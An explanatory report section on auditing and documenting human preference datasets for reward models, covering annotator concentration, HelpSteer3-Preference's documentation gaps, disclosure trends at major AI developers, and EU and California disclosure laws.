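For every pair, the developer should record the source, date and licence of the prompt, the model that wrote each response, and a code for each annotator. The developer can then tabulate win rates by model to see whether a reward model could succeed by recognising one model's style. If one model's responses win 80% of their pairs, the developer should add pairs in which both responses come from that model. RM-Bench takes its chat responses from a single model for the same reason.

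The number of labels per annotator also matters. According to *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), 20 people gave 80% of the feedback in HH-RLHF. Even if those 20 contributed equally, the feedback is at least as concentrated as if about 31 people had each given an equal share. These annotators also wrote the prompts, so a small group determined most of the topics as well as the labels. Anthropic chose its Mechanical Turk workers partly because they were prolific, which probably increased the concentration.

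OpenAssistant drew on a much larger group of volunteers, over 13,000 by its creators' count. But about 89% of those who answered a survey were men, so a large number of contributors does not guarantee a diverse group.

Replacing part of a conversation can introduce errors too. Many HelpSteer3-Preference prompts come from chats with ChatGPT, and NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with text from other models. The dataset's page, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3*, includes an example in which the user asks to change a symbol in a line of code that begins "tasks_B". No earlier reply contains that line, presumably because it was in a reply NVIDIA replaced. All three published labels rank the response that made a similar change elsewhere in the code above the one that corrected the line the user quoted.

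Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes produces unnatural conversations, but they consider the problem rare after reading about a hundred. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate. If 3% of conversations had such a fault, a random hundred would contain none about 5% of the time. An auditor can search for these cases by checking whether text that a user quotes from an earlier reply appears in that reply.

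### Three formats for documentation

Developers can answer many of an auditor's questions in advance by documenting how they made the dataset. Three published formats have different emphases:

| Format | What the creators should describe |
|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) | Why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, suitable and unsuitable uses, distribution and maintenance |
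| Data statements (Bender and Friedman, 2018) | How they selected the texts, which languages and dialects these use, who wrote and annotated them, and in what situation |
| CrowdWorkSheets (Díaz and colleagues, 2022) | How they defined the task, chose annotators, selected and paid through a platform, analysed disagreement, and released and maintained the labels |

A datasheet covers the whole dataset, a data statement is most useful for judging whose language and views the dataset represents, and CrowdWorkSheets give the most detail on annotation. Documentation for a preference dataset also needs details such as which models wrote the responses and how consistent annotators were on repeated pairs.

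*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently stated how researchers recruited annotators, what expertise the annotators had and how much they labelled. They often omitted annotators' training, language proficiency, pay and demographics, as well as agreement values and how researchers resolved disagreements. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven.

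The researchers score each task by the percentage of applicable details it reports, so a task that reports 12 of 16 scores 75%. Which details apply depends on the task. For example, the researchers expect demographic information for subjective judgements, but they do not expect an agreement figure from a task with one annotator.

A language model extracted the details from the papers. Alpha was 0.606 between the model's answers and the researchers' agreed answers, and 0.585 among the researchers themselves. Even specialists often disagreed about what a paper had reported, which is a reason to publish these details in a standard form instead of scattering them through the text.

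### A record for HelpSteer3-Preference

The following record combines the main details from NVIDIA's paper and dataset page:

| Item | Documented | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Scale AI and Translated recruited and managed over 6,400 annotators | How the vendors found and screened candidates |
| Qualifications | A relevant degree for STEM, software engineering experience for Code, fluency for Multilingual | Requirements for General |
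| Location | Percentages by country for each subset | Age, gender and political views |
| Pay | Scale AI considers skills, project and local living costs; active annotators at Translated earn at least the local minimum wage | Amounts paid and time allowed per pair |
| Guidelines | Detailed instructions in an appendix | The vendors' training materials |
| Labels per item | Three to five | How many pairs had each number |
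| Exclusions | Rules for removing pairs and outlying labels | How much each rule removed, and agreement beforehand |
| Tool policy | Web search allowed, language models banned | How the vendors enforced the ban, and how often annotators broke it |
| Individual labels | Up to three per pair, with reasons | Outlying labels and annotator codes |

This is better documentation than most datasets have, but only a careful reader would notice the gaps. It would score nine out of nine on a checklist that counts whether each item appears. The word "individual" is also easy to misread, because the published labels probably exclude the outliers. If so, outsiders cannot recalculate agreement on the original labels. Without annotator codes, they also can't estimate anyone's error rate or find out how many people produced most of the labels.

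Even the documented figures need checking. The paper reports annotators from 77 countries and regions, and its table has 77 country codes. But the United Kingdom appears as both GB and UK, and Greece as both GR and EL, so the true number is 75 at most.

Xu and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's labels. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* adds that each label should have a pseudonymous annotator code, with as much background information about the annotator as privacy allows. In a small pool of annotators, a combination of country, age and profession could identify one of them, so developers may have to publish broad categories or only totals.

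### What major developers disclose

Chalkidis examined public documents for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and graded the answers to ten questions on a scale from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information). Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave detailed answers, and only for early models. Later documents contained much less about how the companies recruited and trained annotators, chose prompts or filtered labels.

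Xu and colleagues date this change to after 2022, but Chalkidis places the well-documented projects in 2022 and 2023. For example, Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes several tests for annotators, although these may have applied only to people who wrote example responses. Chalkidis was the only grader, and the working paper has some wrong release dates, so the individual grades are less reliable than the finding of an overall decline.

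Companies still acknowledge that annotators exist. Anthropic's system cards for Claude 3, Claude 4 and Claude Fable 5.1 all mention workers who select preferred responses. Readers can learn from these statements that the company uses human preferences, but cannot use them to judge the quality of the labels.

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment by university researchers, also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The index covers far more than annotation, but *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) cites it as evidence that large technology companies usually don't name their suppliers of data work.

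The Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO), a Dutch non-profit, has therefore tried to identify these suppliers. Dias reports that it found at least 30 platforms working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, including 18 that supply Amazon. Data work includes collecting photographs and moderating posts as well as comparing responses, so SOMO's map does not show who produced any particular preference dataset. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

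Outside investigation is difficult because annotators often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and many don't know who the final client is. Dias found people in Brazil checking facts for Meta through the platform Appen, with about 90 seconds for each post. Under this pressure, some used ChatGPT. Although this was not preference labelling, it shows why a record of pay and time limits helps outsiders judge the labels.

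### Reasons for secrecy and legal requirements

Developers rarely explain why they withhold details about annotation. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing how it built its training dataset. Competition is a plausible reason to keep preference labels private, since they are expensive and a rival could train on them. It is a weaker reason to withhold annotators' pay or average agreement, which would help a rival little. Safety could justify withholding dangerous prompts, but not the number of annotators who judged them.

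Chalkidis suggests three further explanations, which are guesses about motives: developers now devote their reports mainly to new abilities and test results, they may have changed little about how they collect preferences, and they increasingly use labels from language models. If the last is right, developers should also publish the share of labels that come from people.

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure about training data but very little about annotators. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The official template covers data used for later tuning as well as for initial training. Providers must also keep more detailed technical documentation for regulators, but they do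 not have to publish it.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size and label types, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and any cleaning or processing. Neither law requires developers to publish who the annotators were, what they earned or how often they agreed. A dataset's buyer can require this information in the contract, but users of the finished model depend on what the developer chooses to publish.
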